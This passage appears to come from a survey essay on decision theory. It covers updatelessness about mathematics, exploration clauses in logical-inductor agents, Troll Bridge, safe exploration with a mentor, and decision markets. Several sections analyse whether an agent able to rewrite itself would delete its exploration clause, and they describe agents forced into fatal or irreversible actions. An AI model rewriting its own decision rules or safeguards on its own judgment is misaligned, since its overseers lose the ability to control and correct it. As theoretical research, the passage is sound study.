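One reader of Soto's argument suggested that the agent should update on everything it computes and remain updateless about everything it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so commitment races would end sensibly, and it could still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in the real world. It would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, but the reader expected such muggings to be rare. An agent that foresaw one could commit itself beforehand or build another agent to handle it.

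This rule would remove much of the difficulty with exploration. If smaller agents' explorations are mathematical facts, the agent can learn from all of them and still pay when Omega tosses an ordinary coin. But the rule has a bigger drawback than the reader mentioned. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the prediction is itself a computation, so an agent following this rule would take both boxes.

Soto first objected that no sharp boundary separates computational from empirical information, a point Soto credits to the philosopher W. V. Quine. The reader answered that the boundary is clear enough for a program with a prior over universes and a channel for observations, since whatever it calculates internally is a computation. Another commenter added that observations rule out worlds that really were consistent, whereas a mathematical question has only one possible answer and uncertainty about it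 comes from limited computing power. This seems an adequate reply for the purpose of designing an agent.

The second objection, that other agents may not adopt the same rule, is harder to answer. Agents that commit before thinking could take advantage of one that always thinks first. Adding commitments to the rule is not an easy fix, because the agent would have to make them before it had thought much about whether they were wise. The reader accepted the loss and remarked that Soto's bargaining example looked more like a warning against being updateless about logic than a reason for it. That is a fair reading of the two-driver example, since both drivers would have done better to think first.

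### An inductor that recognizes the false digit

Alex Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, questions whether complete updatelessness about mathematics is a coherent goal, unlike the partial updatelessness that policy selection provides.

The argument uses a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose prices must form a probability distribution at every stage. When conditioned on a theory's theorems, it behaves like a logical inductor for that theory. It therefore looks like the fixed prior that an updateless agent needs, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* found missing.

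Appel gives the agent the limit of a universal inductor, which is what its probabilities approach with unlimited computation, and lets it condition on a long opening stretch of the binary digits of pi. Omega then runs a mugging on a much later digit. If the digit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid on a 0. If it is 0, Omega asks for $1. For an agent that gives probability p to the digit being 1, a policy of paying is worth

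```
2p − (1 − p)  =  3p − 1
```

An agent with p at one half expects to gain 50 cents and pays. But the universal inductor's p is already very close to the truth. A short program can print the digits of pi, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then differs needs a longer program, so the inductor gives that sequence little probability. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* had already used this to explain why such an inductor can't serve as an updateless prior. The inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, not about what computations will return.

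Appel notes that the agent does very well as a result. If the digit is 1, it adopts the policy of paying, which costs almost nothing in expectation, and collects the $2. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay and loses nothing. In effect, the agent can tell when it is in a simulation with a false digit.

Appel argues that it would be extremely hard for Omega to falsify the agent's calculations too, so that everything in the simulation agreed on the wrong digit. Some of the inductor's traders compute pi by well-known methods, and others use methods no one has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, some estimate digits by random sampling, and some check themselves for tampering and report errors. To mislead them all, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics, so on this view there is no clean alternative mathematics for it to simulate. Appel compares this to asking what an algorithm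 would do if a basic matrix operation it relies on did not exist.

Omega could alter only the calculations it recognizes as computing pi, but then the outcome depends on how the agent happens to think. Suppose the true digit is 1, and Omega simulates two inductors in a world where the digit is supposed to be 0. Most of the wealth in inductor A belongs to traders whose methods Omega doesn't recognize, so A stays confident that the digit is 1 and would pay. In inductor B, Omega alters the wealthiest traders, so B believes that the digit is 0 and would refuse. Omega rewards only A, although both agents act on the same principles.

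Appel concludes that the problem is unfair because the reward depends on the details of an agent's thinking. Demski and colleagues exclude such problems by assumption in their proof that UDT has no reason to rewrite itself. An agent that knew how Omega would tamper with its beliefs could rewrite itself to pay whenever it noticed the tampering, if Omega then simulated the rewritten version. Appel sees this as a trick for controlling what Omega computes rather than a reason to care about mathematically impossible worlds.

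#### Muggings that need no false mathematics

Two comments on Appel's argument narrow its scope. The first is that the digit in a logical mugging is supposed to be one the agent can't compute in advance. A logical inductor with limited time gives such a digit a probability of about one half, so it doesn't recognize anything as false. This is correct for policy selection, where the market has run only to stage f(n). But Appel's agent has unlimited computation before it chooses, which removes the ignorance the problem depends on. The argument therefore shows that the limit of a universal inductor is the wrong prior, but not that an early market would be.

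The second comment constructs a mugging in which Omega never simulates a false digit. At an early time, neither Omega nor the agent can learn anything about whether a certain digit of pi is odd. At a later time, both can compute it. The steps are

```
early:   Omega sets q to its probability that the agent
         would pay, given that the digit is odd
later:   if the digit is even, the agent gets $10 with probability q
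         if the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $1
```

A policy of paying that Omega can foresee is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1, or $4.50, and refusing is worth nothing. Omega makes its forecast only while it doesn't know whether the digit is odd, as a person might forecast what a friend would do if a sum came out odd. An agent that waits to choose until it knows the digit is odd will still want to keep its dollar. Appel's complaint about unfairness doesn't apply here, so an agent can have a good reason to be updateless about a mathematical fact without needing any alternative mathematics.

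### When looking first is worth more

Neither comment refutes Appel's other argument, because it uses ordinary chance. An auxiliary bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75 percent of the time. Omega bases the mugging on the second bit, with the same payoffs as before. If that bit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid $1 on a 0. The agent may look at the auxiliary bit before it chooses a policy.

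An agent that always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or $0.50 on average. An agent that looks first can compare the policies separately for each value of the bit:

```
auxiliary bit is 1:   pay is worth   0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1  =   $1.25
auxiliary bit is 0:   pay is worth   0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1  =  −$0.25
```

It therefore pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1, and averages 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625. Looking first is better, even though the agent remains updateless about the second bit.

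This holds only if Omega keeps the auxiliary bit's actual value when it imagines the second bit being 0. Suppose Omega always imagines an auxiliary bit of 0. An agent that pays only when the auxiliary bit is 1 then never qualifies for the $2 but still pays $1 in an eighth of all rounds, so it loses 12.5 cents on average. It should have chosen its policy before looking. The best policy in that case is to pay only when the auxiliary bit is 0, because that is the only response Omega checks.

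Appel generalizes the example. Let x be the information that the predictor holds fixed in its imagined case, let y be what it varies, and let r(p, y) be the reward for following policy p on the possible values of y. Then

```
average over x of  max over p of  E( r(p, y) | x )   ≥   max over p of  E( r(p, y) )
```

The agent on the left chooses a policy after learning x, and the agent on the right chooses one policy for every x. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that knows x can always choose the policy it would have chosen without knowing x. An agent should therefore update on everything the predictor will hold fixed and then choose a policy for the rest. Appel cautions that the proof uses classical probability, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

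Demski and colleagues reach the same rule with a biased coin. Omega picks the bias uniformly at random and shows the agent some practice flips before the toss that counts. With $10 and $100 at stake, paying is worthwhile if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega asks only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, the agent should use them. For example, it should pay after eight heads in eight flips, when the chance of another is 9/10, but refuse after ten heads in ten flips, when the chance is 11/12. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

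An agent can apply the same test to decide which results of exploration it may use. If Omega imagines the agent with its actual records and changes only the latest toss, the agent can learn from those records and still pay. LIEDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem because it treats a price as fixed, even though the price would have been different if LIEDT had followed another policy.

To apply the rule, an agent must know what the predictor holds fixed, and it may have to learn that by observation or experiment. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to work this out from its own beliefs. For a set of possible observations o, the expected utility of a policy, or of a single response φ, divides into branches:

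```
E(u | φ)  =  sum over o of  P(o | φ) × E(u | φ, o)
```

If φ affects only the utility in the agent's own branch, and not the probabilities of the branches, the other terms in the sum are the same for every choice, so the agent can act as if it had updated. In counterfactual mugging, φ also changes the utility in the other branch, so the agent keeps that branch in the sum.

It is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns mathematical facts. A logical inductor's knowledge includes all its current prices, so Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the agent's whole state of belief. But a sentence listing these prices is longer than any the market has priced so far, so the agent has no probabilities for the branches it needs to compare. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat that extends the inductor's beliefs to such long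 sentences, but they have not yet shown that an agent built on it would update in the right cases.

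## What exploration costs, and whether an agent would keep the rule

In the problems so far, an agent that explores badly loses one round's payoff and continues. Some mistakes would leave it with no later rounds. Alex Appel's *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An exploration clause gives such an action a positive probability whenever it is available.

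Suppose an agent explores with probability ε by choosing uniformly among k actions, one of which is fatal. The chance that it picks the fatal action at least once in n decisions is

```
1 − (1 − ε/k)^n
```

With ε at 0.1 percent and two actions, the chance that exploration has broken the commitment at least once is about 39 percent after 1,000 decisions and more than 99 percent after 10,000. If ε is ten times smaller, the agent still reaches the same risk after about ten times as many decisions.

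### Exploring less and less often

An agent could instead let ε shrink over time. *Density zero exploration* credits the idea to Garrabrant and looks for a schedule on which the agent explores on a share of days that approaches zero, but still often enough to bankrupt any trader that keeps making a good action look bad.

If the agent explores on day n with probability 2^(−n), it explores only about once ever, and a wealthy trader can survive that. A probability of 1/n is more promising because the expected number of explorations grows without limit, reaching about 7 after 1,000 days and 14 after a million. But a trader could limit itself to distorting prices on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring on those days add up to just 1, so the agent might keep making mistakes on them forever, and they could be the days that matter most.

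To solve this, Garrabrant considers every infinite set X of days that a fast program can pick out, and gives each set a positive weight p(X) so that the weights add up to 1. On the kth day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring. Within each set these contributions add up to infinity, so no trader can safely specialize in it. The total probability of exploring on a given day still falls towards zero over time.

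Slow feedback complicates this. According to *a difficulty with density zero exploration*, the obvious way to ensure that the agent explores infinitely often is to have a trader sell the sentence saying that exploration will happen. But the trader's potential debt may keep growing while it waits to learn whether the agent explored. If it limits its bets, it may fail to enforce the schedule. The difficulty goes away if the agent gets prompt enough feedback on some predictable subset of days.

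When actions have only short-term effects, density-zero exploration lets an agent learn about all its options and still act optimally in the limit. It doesn't remove the danger from irreversible actions, as *density zero exploration* acknowledges. As a worked illustration, suppose an agent with two actions, one of them fatal, explores on its nth decision with probability 1/(n + 999). It starts at 0.1 percent and explores less and less:

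| Decisions made | Chance of disaster, fixed ε of 0.1 percent | Chance of disaster, shrinking ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 70% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 90% |

The shrinking schedule delays the disaster, but the probability of disaster still approaches 1. To keep that probability below 1 forever, the agent would have to limit the expected total number of times it explores the fatal action. A wealthy trader could then outlast the agent's explorations of that action.

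### Agents that must try everything

The same conflict arises for agents that don't explore at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that eventually act optimally in any computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. Its main standard, strong asymptotic optimality, requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best that is still available. This standard is lenient, because an agent in an inescapable trap meets it automatically.

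Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually makes every possible event either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it became unable to seriously harm itself.

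In the proof, the agent has many opportunities to try something but tries it only finitely often. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give it the maximum reward forever if it tried once more. The agent must do well in that environment too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every attempt. If each attempt has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving them all is zero. The theorem assumes the real environment never offers near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

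An agent with the guarantee would have to jump from a great height to find out whether it could fly. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly this way. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

A more recent universal agent, designed for a very broad class of environments, explores at random at a fixed rate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that with suitable settings it comes within any chosen margin of the best value available from the history it has reached. A guarantee this strong requires some randomness. They cite an earlier result that for every deterministic agent, there is an environment where it falls short of the best value by at least a quarter of the largest possible reward.

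Kim and Lee's guarantee is similarly lenient about traps. Their agent takes each action with at least a fixed probability, so it will eventually carry out any short fatal sequence that it keeps getting the chance to start. With two actions and a 1 percent exploration rate, the agent has at least a 1 in 8 million chance of carrying out a given three-step sequence at each opportunity.

### Whether an agent would remove the clause

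Appel expects an agent with an exploration clause to delete that clause once it can rewrite itself. The example is AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. By AIXI's own beliefs, adding random exploration would make that policy worse. Appel also finds it awkward that an exploring agent normally maximizes expected utility but suddenly stops doing so when it explores.

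Demski replied that an agent would keep the clause if exploring was useful and the agent could recognize this. The reply starts from the chicken rule, which applies to agents that choose by searching for proofs. Such an agent looks for proofs of statements like "if I take the $10, my utility is 10" and takes the action with the highest proven utility. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, because a false premise implies anything. Under the chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If its axioms are consistent, it can never find such a proof, so it never has to take an action for this reason.

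*Troll Bridge*, a post that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, connects this rule to random exploration through a series of small changes:

```
take the action if you can prove that you won't take it
take the action if its probability is 0
take the action if its probability is below ε
take the action at random with probability ε
```

A consistent agent that gives zero probability only to statements it can disprove never acts on the first or second rule. The third rule, which the post calls epsilon-chicken, and the fourth make the agent take actions it thinks are worse. The chicken rule lets an agent reason about its alternatives, while actual exploration also gives it experience of them.

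An agent would gain nothing by deleting the chicken rule and could lose its ability to reason about the actions it rejects. Demski compares keeping the rule to transparent Newcomb, where what the agent would do if it saw a full box affects whether the box is full. Similarly, what the agent would do if it saw a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it sees no such proof. It seems to Demski that the same applies to exploration.

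The comparison is weaker for exploration, because an exploring agent actually takes a loss. In logical inductor decision theory, larger agents get the benefit instead of the one that explores. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore gains by deleting its clause and leaving the smaller agents' clauses in place. But if every agent did this, exploration would no longer threaten the wealthy trader.

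Keeping the exploration clause is therefore itself a commitment. An agent that chose before knowing its size would accept an average loss of 5 cents from exploring in the 5-and-10 problem, because it might otherwise lose $5 every time. An agent that already knew its size and the smaller agents' results would prefer not to explore. If exploring could be fatal, even the agent that chose in advance might refuse.

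Demski thought the analogy between the chicken rule and exploration might fail as theorists understood them better. Results about self-modification in proof-based agents depend heavily on Löb's theorem, which doesn't hold when "provable" is replaced with "at least 95 percent probable". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski advised against forcing exploration just to improve learning guarantees, because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world if it had one.

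#### What the theorems on self-modification cover

*Understanding Trust* calls a property "tiling" if an agent has no motive to change it in itself. The paper's simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy in one calculation and so never has to trust a later decision. Demski and colleagues also prove that UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, never strictly prefers to modify itself. UDT 1.0 is closer to a real agent, which must judge its later choices before it knows what they will be.

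The main theorem for UDT 1.0 needs several assumptions:

- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way outwardly and already having the new response.
- Each modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications.
- The best response to one observation stays the best when the agent also takes account of its response to another. This rules out problems like the one with the red and green buttons.
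- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it can identify now.
- The agent is certain that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

An agent with an exploration clause knows that the last assumption doesn't hold for it, so the theorems don't show that it would keep the clause. They give more support to Appel's side, because they describe agents that always maximize and see no advantage in changing that.

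The fairness assumption lets an agent's utility depend on what it does in response to each observation, but not on how its program arrives at that response. It allows a predictor that foresees every act, random or not, because the predictor is reacting to behaviour. If the agent's random signal counts as one of its observations, its response to the signal is also part of its policy. The assumption excludes a world that rewards a deliberate act but punishes the same act when the exploration clause causes it, because the payoff then depends on how the agent decides.

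An agent also can't easily learn from experience whether to permanently delete its exploration clause. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can't learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences.

### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is a problem in which the world reacts to the exploration clause directly. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up if the agent crosses because it is exploring. In the version from *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the payoffs are

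```
U  =   5    if the agent stays
U  =  10    if the agent crosses and is not exploring
U  =   0    if the agent crosses and is exploring
```

An agent that learns only from its payoffs can get stuck here. As a worked illustration, suppose it explores on 1 percent of rounds by choosing between crossing and staying with equal probability. It would record these averages:

| The agent's habit | Recorded value of crossing | Recorded value of staying |
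|---|---|---|
| Cross | 9.95 | 5 |
| Stay | 0 | 5 |

Either habit, crossing or staying off the bridge, sustains itself. An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous crosses only when it explores, and the troll confirms its belief every time. LICDT does worse because it judges crossing only by what happened when it explored. It therefore values crossing at 0 whatever its habit, and chooses not to cross.

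#### A proof that stops the agent from crossing

An agent that reasons about its own program can stop crossing even if it starts with accurate beliefs. The argument uses Löb's theorem in this form: if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Demski sketches the argument for policy selection, in which a market that has run to stage f(n) chooses the policy for the agent on day n:

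```
1.  Suppose there is a proof by stage f(n) that crossing yields 0.
2.  Suppose the agent crosses anyway.
3.  Given the proof, the early market values crossing at 0 and
    staying at 5, so the policy it prefers is to stay.
    The agent can therefore be crossing only because it is exploring.
4.  So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing yields 0.
5.  Steps 1 to 4 show that if "crossing yields 0" is provable
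    by stage f(n), then it is true.
6.  By Löb's theorem, crossing yields 0.
```

Step 6 no longer depends on the supposition in step 1. Once the market has found this proof, it values crossing at 0, and the agent crosses only when it explores. The conclusion is then true because the agent never crosses deliberately. The argument holds only when n is large enough for the early market's beliefs to be nearly consistent, so the agent may cross safely and collect 10 a round for a long time before it stops crossing deliberately.

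A slower-growing f only delays this. Suppose the market needs 100 stages to find the proof. If f(n) is the square root of n, the agent stops crossing at n = 10,000, and if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm, it stops at about 10^30. In counterfactual mugging, the logical coins can get harder to compute as n grows, so the early market can remain unable to predict them. Here, one proof covers every sufficiently large n. If f stopped growing, the market that chooses policies might never find the proof, but it would also stop improving.

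Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens if a trader with 90 percent of the initial wealth strongly favours crossing. Demski answered that if the market becomes certain of a statement as soon as someone proves it, such a trader loses its influence once there is a proof that crossing is bad. If the market comes to believe proven statements quickly but not immediately, the gap might block the argument. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail. *Troll Bridge* later reports that agents using logical induction eventually find the proof that crossing is bad and stop crossing, but it omits the proof of this result.

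*Troll Bridge* also gives a version for an agent that knows all the consequences of its beliefs and gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of 0. The agent refuses to cross even if an explosion is worth -0.000001, because the proof makes it certain that crossing would lead to one. It would cross if it thought the probability of an explosion was below 99.99999 percent.

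#### Whether the problem is fair

Appel opposes exploration clauses but thinks Troll Bridge is a bad argument against them. Randomized trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and the troll penalizes them. Similar trolls would defeat most standard learning methods. For example, if an algorithm adds a bonus for the information an action might provide, a troll can blow up the bridge whenever the bonus is large enough. Appel suspects that people would also fail if the troll reacted to the thought "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens".

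Demski largely agrees about agents that learn only from payoffs. Whether they cross depends on their initial beliefs, and avoiding an action that has gone badly every time is not foolish. Demski counts a problem as a real Troll Bridge only if the agent refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, but could clearly have crossed safely. If the troll also punished anyone without a record of safe crossings, no one could build up such a record. The agent could not succeed, so its refusal would not be a mistake.

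The version with the proof passes both tests. But a commenter on *Troll Bridge* considered the reasoning sane even in that version, at least for an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was good, which would mean it had proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should expect the bridge to blow up if it crosses.

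Demski compared this to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players give up their queen and that a bad player would spoil the checkmate, and concludes that the sacrifice is a mistake. Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a foolish-looking move. But this reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because the player expects mistakes to follow it.

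This objection works better against agents that use probabilities than against those that need proofs. An agent that can't prove the bridge safe has some reason to stay off it, but one that can weigh risks has no independent reason to think crossing foolish, and it may have crossed safely thousands of times. So Appel seems right that the troll is unfair as a test of learning, and Demski seems right that the agent's certainty reveals a flaw in its reasoning. The fairness assumption in *Understanding Trust* excludes both versions, because the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses.

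Removing the chicken rule or the exploration clause would remove the troll's trigger but bring back the false beliefs that those rules prevent. *Troll Bridge* calls this a catch-22. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests that an agent could keep two estimates for each action, one of what would follow if it learned that it took the action and one of what the action would bring about. The estimates should agree in real situations but could differ in hypothetical ones. In step 3, the agent could then still expect crossing to bring about 10 and cross deliberately, so the proof would fail. Demski had not yet built an agent that worked this way.

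### When exploring itself needs a commitment

In most of the conflicts described so far, exploring undermines a commitment, but in a decision market the decision maker has to commit to exploring. Experts in such a market forecast the outcome of each available action, and the decision maker chooses an action based on their forecasts. Bets about the actions not taken are void, as they are in a logical inductor.

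Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers, A or B. The markets give A a 60 percent chance of finishing the project on time and B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80 percent, and is paid for improving the forecast for whichever developer is hired. If the expert reports honestly and the manager hires the developer with the better forecast, B gets the job and the expert earns nothing. So the expert pretends B is worse than A. The manager hires A, and the expert collects a reward for correcting A's forecast.

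Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to report honestly only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will never choose an action, the experts' payments cannot depend on whether their forecasts for it are right. The market must also divide each payment by the probability of the action that was chosen, because otherwise an expert gains by making the manager more likely to choose the action whose forecast they improved.

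A worked illustration shows why. Suppose the market pays experts for reducing the squared error of the forecast, and the manager hires the developer with the worse forecast 1 percent of the time. The expert can report honestly or lower B's forecast to 65 percent:

| Rule | Expected payment for honesty | Expected payment for lying about B |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the better forecast | 0 | 0.01 |
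| Randomize, without adjusting payments | 0.0001 | about 0.0097 |
| Randomize and divide payments by the probability | 0.01 | −0.0125 |

The adjusted payments make the expert's expected earnings independent of whom the manager is likely to hire, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. Randomizing lowers the manager's chance of a punctual project from 80 to 79.9 percent, but the lie would have lowered it to 70 percent. The scheme does add financial risk. If the manager has a 1 percent chance of hiring the less promising developer, that developer's market pays out 100 times the usual amount when the hire happens. As the probability approaches zero, the worst possible loss grows without limit. The result assumes that experts care only about their expected payment for the current forecast, since an expert who reports repeatedly might mislead others first and profit by correcting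 them later.

Once the forecasts are in, the random draw can't improve them and might select the wrong developer, so the manager has no more use for it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) notes that it is in the decision maker's interest to take the action with the best forecast. But if experts expect the manager to do that, they again have a reason to mislead. Like the hitchhiker who has reached town, the manager has already benefited from being expected to follow through, and now stands only to lose by doing so. A manager who updates on the forecasts would cancel the draw, while one who follows the policy that was best before the forecasts came in would go through with it.

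Abandoning the draw may do limited harm in practice. In that paper's simulations, agents trained with a deterministic rule mostly learned to make reports similar to those of agents trained with a randomized one. An agent that understates its forecasts is vulnerable to later agents with the same information, who can profit by correcting them.

Other designs avoid the need for a commitment. Chen, Ruberry and Shnayder consider asking a single expert to recommend an action instead of forecasting the results of each action. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision maker scores the forecasts against their own information about each action instead of the outcome. Forecasts for actions not taken can then be scored too, so the decision maker can always choose the best action. The method relies on the decision maker having such information and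 using it honestly.

### Exploring because the information is worth it

An agent can also explore because it expects to learn something useful, without a separate rule that overrides its choices. If it cares about later rounds, the best policy under its beliefs already includes every experiment whose expected benefit outweighs the expected loss, so it has no reason to delete those experiments.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate how such an agent starts and stops exploring. One action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that this date never comes. The agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9, and values are scaled so that receiving 1 forever is worth 1. There is a 25 percent chance that the uncertain action pays from the start, so the agent compares

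```
never try it:                   0.5
try it once at the start:       0.25 × 1  +  0.75 × 0.45              =  0.5875
try it again after it fails
at step 100:                    at most  (102/103) × 0.45  +  1/103   ≈  0.455
```

The agent is left with 0.45 after giving up one reward of 0.5. Trying the action at the start is worthwhile, but after a failure at step 100, the agent never tries it again. If the date comes after that step, the agent will miss half the available reward forever. Cohen and colleagues consider this loss reasonable where exploring is dangerous, because the agent doesn't have to try everything.

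This kind of exploration depends heavily on the agent's prior. Appel cites a result by Jan Leike and Hutter in which AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from a particular sequence of actions leads to permanent misery. It follows the sequence forever and never finds out whether the belief is true, like an agent influenced by the wealthy trader. Appel expects this to be rare in practice, because an agent can learn about most real dangers without experiencing them. For example, people can learn about nuclear war from small tests and models.

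A commenter objected that some dangers give no warning, and that what counts as a trap depends on how an agent describes its uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to heaven with 70 percent probability and to hell otherwise, while another gives even odds. The first action is clearly better, but if the agent treats the chance as a set of possible worlds in which the result is already fixed, the first action is a trap in some of them. The commenter concluded that no agent can avoid every trap, and that designers should aim for one that acts well by the designers' own best beliefs. The commenter added that explicit exploration methods remain useful partly because the ideal policy is harder to compute.

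LIDT agents can't explore in this way, because each cares only about its payoff in a single round and so has no later use for the information. Exploring this way also wouldn't resolve every conflict with predictors. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* points out that experiments alone can't distinguish between hypotheses in which an action's payoff depends on which action the agent actually takes. An agent that always one-boxes and finds the box full still doesn't know what it would have found if it had two-boxed.

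#### Testing hypotheses that promise more

Oesterheld and colleagues offer an approach that relies neither on a random clause nor on a prior over possible worlds. In each round, their agent chooses an action and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each hypothesis also recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average.
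- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by taking the recommended action. The total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

A hypothesis whose promises are met never builds up such a shortfall, so the agent must eventually raise its own estimates to match those promises. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much.

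In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payment and 0 otherwise. An agent that could work out all the consequences of its program would contradict itself. If it knew that it would take the sure payment, the other option would be worth 1, so it would take that instead. Their agent avoids the contradiction by learning to take the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always right, while the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

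The tests don't protect the agent from traps. If the agent considers every hypothesis that a fast program can compute, one of them always recommends the fatal action and predicts a reward of 1. The agent must keep testing that hypothesis unless the agent already earns close to 1. Cohen and colleagues' theorem has the same exception. The theory sets this problem aside by requiring only the best reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds.

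#### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. It is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed both a weak mentor and earlier agents that were guaranteed to become optimal.

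The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, but must be someone the designers trust not to cause a disaster. Alternatively, the agent could explore for itself while a person blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the person can recognize every danger in time. They doubt that anyone can in complex environments, where a mentor might avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated and unfamiliar to occur to them. Appel also favours having the agent ask a human early on, when it suspects a trap, and act on its own more often as it learns.
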